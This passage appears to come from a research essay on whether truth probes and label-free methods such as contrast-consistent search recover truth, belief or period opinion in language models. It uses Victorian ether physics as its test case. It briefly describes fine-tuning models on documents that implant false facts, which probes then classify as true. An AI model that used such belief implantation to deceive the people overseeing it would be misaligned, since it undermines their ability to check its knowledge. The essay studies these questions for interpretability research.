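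Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear, or how well it fits its context, instead of belief. Frequency across all training text is an unlikely explanation, because physicists affirmed the ether for decades and hardly anyone wrote the claims that Victorians rejected, yet the two groups scored about the same. Likelihood in modern prose is a better candidate. Modern authors mostly mention the ether to say that it doesn't exist, so a plain assertion that it does is unlikely. A Victorian persona would make that assertion more likely without doing the same for the rejected claims, which matches the results. The researchers could test this by calculating each statement's log loss with and without the persona, then checking whether period beliefs still score differently from rejected claims whose log loss changed by the same amount.

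*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on documents that present false facts as true. On multiple-choice questions, truth probes then mostly classified the implanted facts as true. The same happened when a prompt supplied the false fact, although telling the model to scrutinise its beliefs weakened the prompted ones more than the trained ones. These results show that a model can score highly on a truth probe and still be wrong about the world in the same way as its sources. They don't refute the world-model hypothesis, since a person who read only forged documents would also end up with a false picture of the world.

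### Testing claims that every author got wrong

The missing test again needs a vintage model, one whose training text ends when writers were still wrong about things that are now settled. Researchers would compare true and false claims that those writers accepted equally and that have the same log loss, so that a truth probe couldn't tell them apart by how likely they were to appear in the text.

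For a cutoff of 1900, one false claim might be that the continents have never moved sideways. Nearly every geologist then would have agreed with it, although geologists had already published descriptions of matching fossils and rocks on opposite sides of oceans.

The test would also need errors that no text available before the cutoff could have exposed. Zoologists believed that coelacanths had died out with the dinosaurs until a living one was caught off South Africa in 1938. A model with a 1930 cutoff should therefore treat "Coelacanths are extinct" and "Trilobites are extinct" alike. If a probe ranked the first claim lower, the most likely explanation would be training text from after the cutoff or an accident of wording. If a difference appeared for the continents and other errors with published counter-evidence, but not for errors like the coelacanth one, it would be much harder to explain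 without a representation of *w*(*t*).

### What a method without labels would find

Since the trouble comes from labels that record a period's opinion, a label-free method such as the contrast-consistent search (CCS) of Burns and colleagues looks like a natural remedy. CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and adds both answers to each. A question about the ether gives the pair

*x*⁺ = "Does light travel through an ether? Yes"

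*x*⁻ = "Does light travel through an ether? No"

The method records the model's activations for both versions. It subtracts the average activation of all "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the final word itself is no longer an obvious difference. It then fits a linear probe that gives each version a probability *p* of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

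*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises probabilities that don't clearly favour one version. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. Giving both versions 0.5 raises the loss to 0.25, and giving both 0.9 raises it to 1.45.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own preferred answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, placing a series of wrong answers before the question reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS remained accurate. This suggested that CCS could find something more reliable than the answer the model was about to give. However, Burns and colleagues noted that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the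 drop may have been caused just by the unusual prompt.

The loss doesn't distinguish truth from belief, as the proof by Farquhar and colleagues shows. Let *h*(*q*) be any assignment of 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to the questions, and suppose a probe sets *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*). The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. This is true of all 2ⁿ possible assignments for *n* questions.

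Three sets of answers about the ether matter here: those physicists would have given in 1880, those physicists would give today, and the true ones. All three are equally consistent. A linear probe can find a given set in a real model only if the model represents it along a direction, which the proof doesn't guarantee. The two probes that Sturgeon and colleagues fitted make the opinion of 1880 and the modern consensus good candidates. It is disputed whether the truth has a direction separate from that of the modern consensus.

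### The most prominent direction

The solution CCS finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many CCS runs separated the two words perfectly instead.

In a version closer to a period belief, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert with whom everyone agreed, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the opinion and the proposed answer used the same word. Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's answer to the question being asked. The prompt showed only that she answered wrongly whenever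 a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. In almost half of the CCS runs, the probe then gave her wrong answer for companies. A reader of Victorian physics similarly has to infer the author's view of the ether from other passages.

Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS doesn't reliably reach a good solution on every dataset.

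*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest recent test. It used politicians' statements and other public claims, labelled for both accuracy and political stance, with no correlation between the two labels. Even when the prompt asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statement's political stance better than its accuracy. In a separate test with mathematical problems, adding a note that some character agreed with a solution lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points for most methods, while changing the solution's grammatical tense lowered it by less than two for most of them.

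Canavan and colleagues also tested probes that were trained on labeled easy facts and then applied to harder questions, as the truth probe for historical personas was. These probes had the political problem too. So training on simple facts doesn't guarantee that a probe will track truth when a set of statements has another prominent feature. The century in which a claim was respectable could easily be such a feature.

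A newer label-free method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that it did no better than guessing when the "right" answer was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing would have led the model to connect that preference with quality. When all authors of a period share an error, the truth might be just as hard to find with this method. But the period's answers should be quite easy to predict from one another, because people who believed in the ether shared many other beliefs.

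Context can also change how accurate a probe is. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs found directions that were at least 90% accurate on general factual questions with no preceding conversation. After longer conversations, the same directions often did worse than chance on such questions. So a direction found without a persona may not represent the same thing when a model is speaking as Darwin.

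The logic of CCS doesn't determine which answer about the ether it would find, and its weak results on changed facts don't help because they come from a different task. My best guess is that it would find the modern consensus without a persona and perhaps the period's belief with one, as happened with Alice. Researchers could test this with a few hundred questions about Victorian science, including half on which Victorian and modern opinion agree. They would fit CCS with and without the persona and compare its answers with both sets of opinions. They still couldn't compare the answers with the truth where it differs from modern opinion.

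Burns and colleagues suggested adding more consistency requirements, and Farquhar and colleagues replied that a representation of someone else's beliefs would probably satisfy those too. The reply is convincing for purely logical requirements, since the ether theory was about as coherent as its successors. Requiring agreement with published measurements would be stricter, because the ether theory had trouble explaining Michelson and Morley's result. But by 1904 Lorentz had modified the theory to fit that result, so a method that selected the answers most consistent with both logic and experiment might still have selected the ether.
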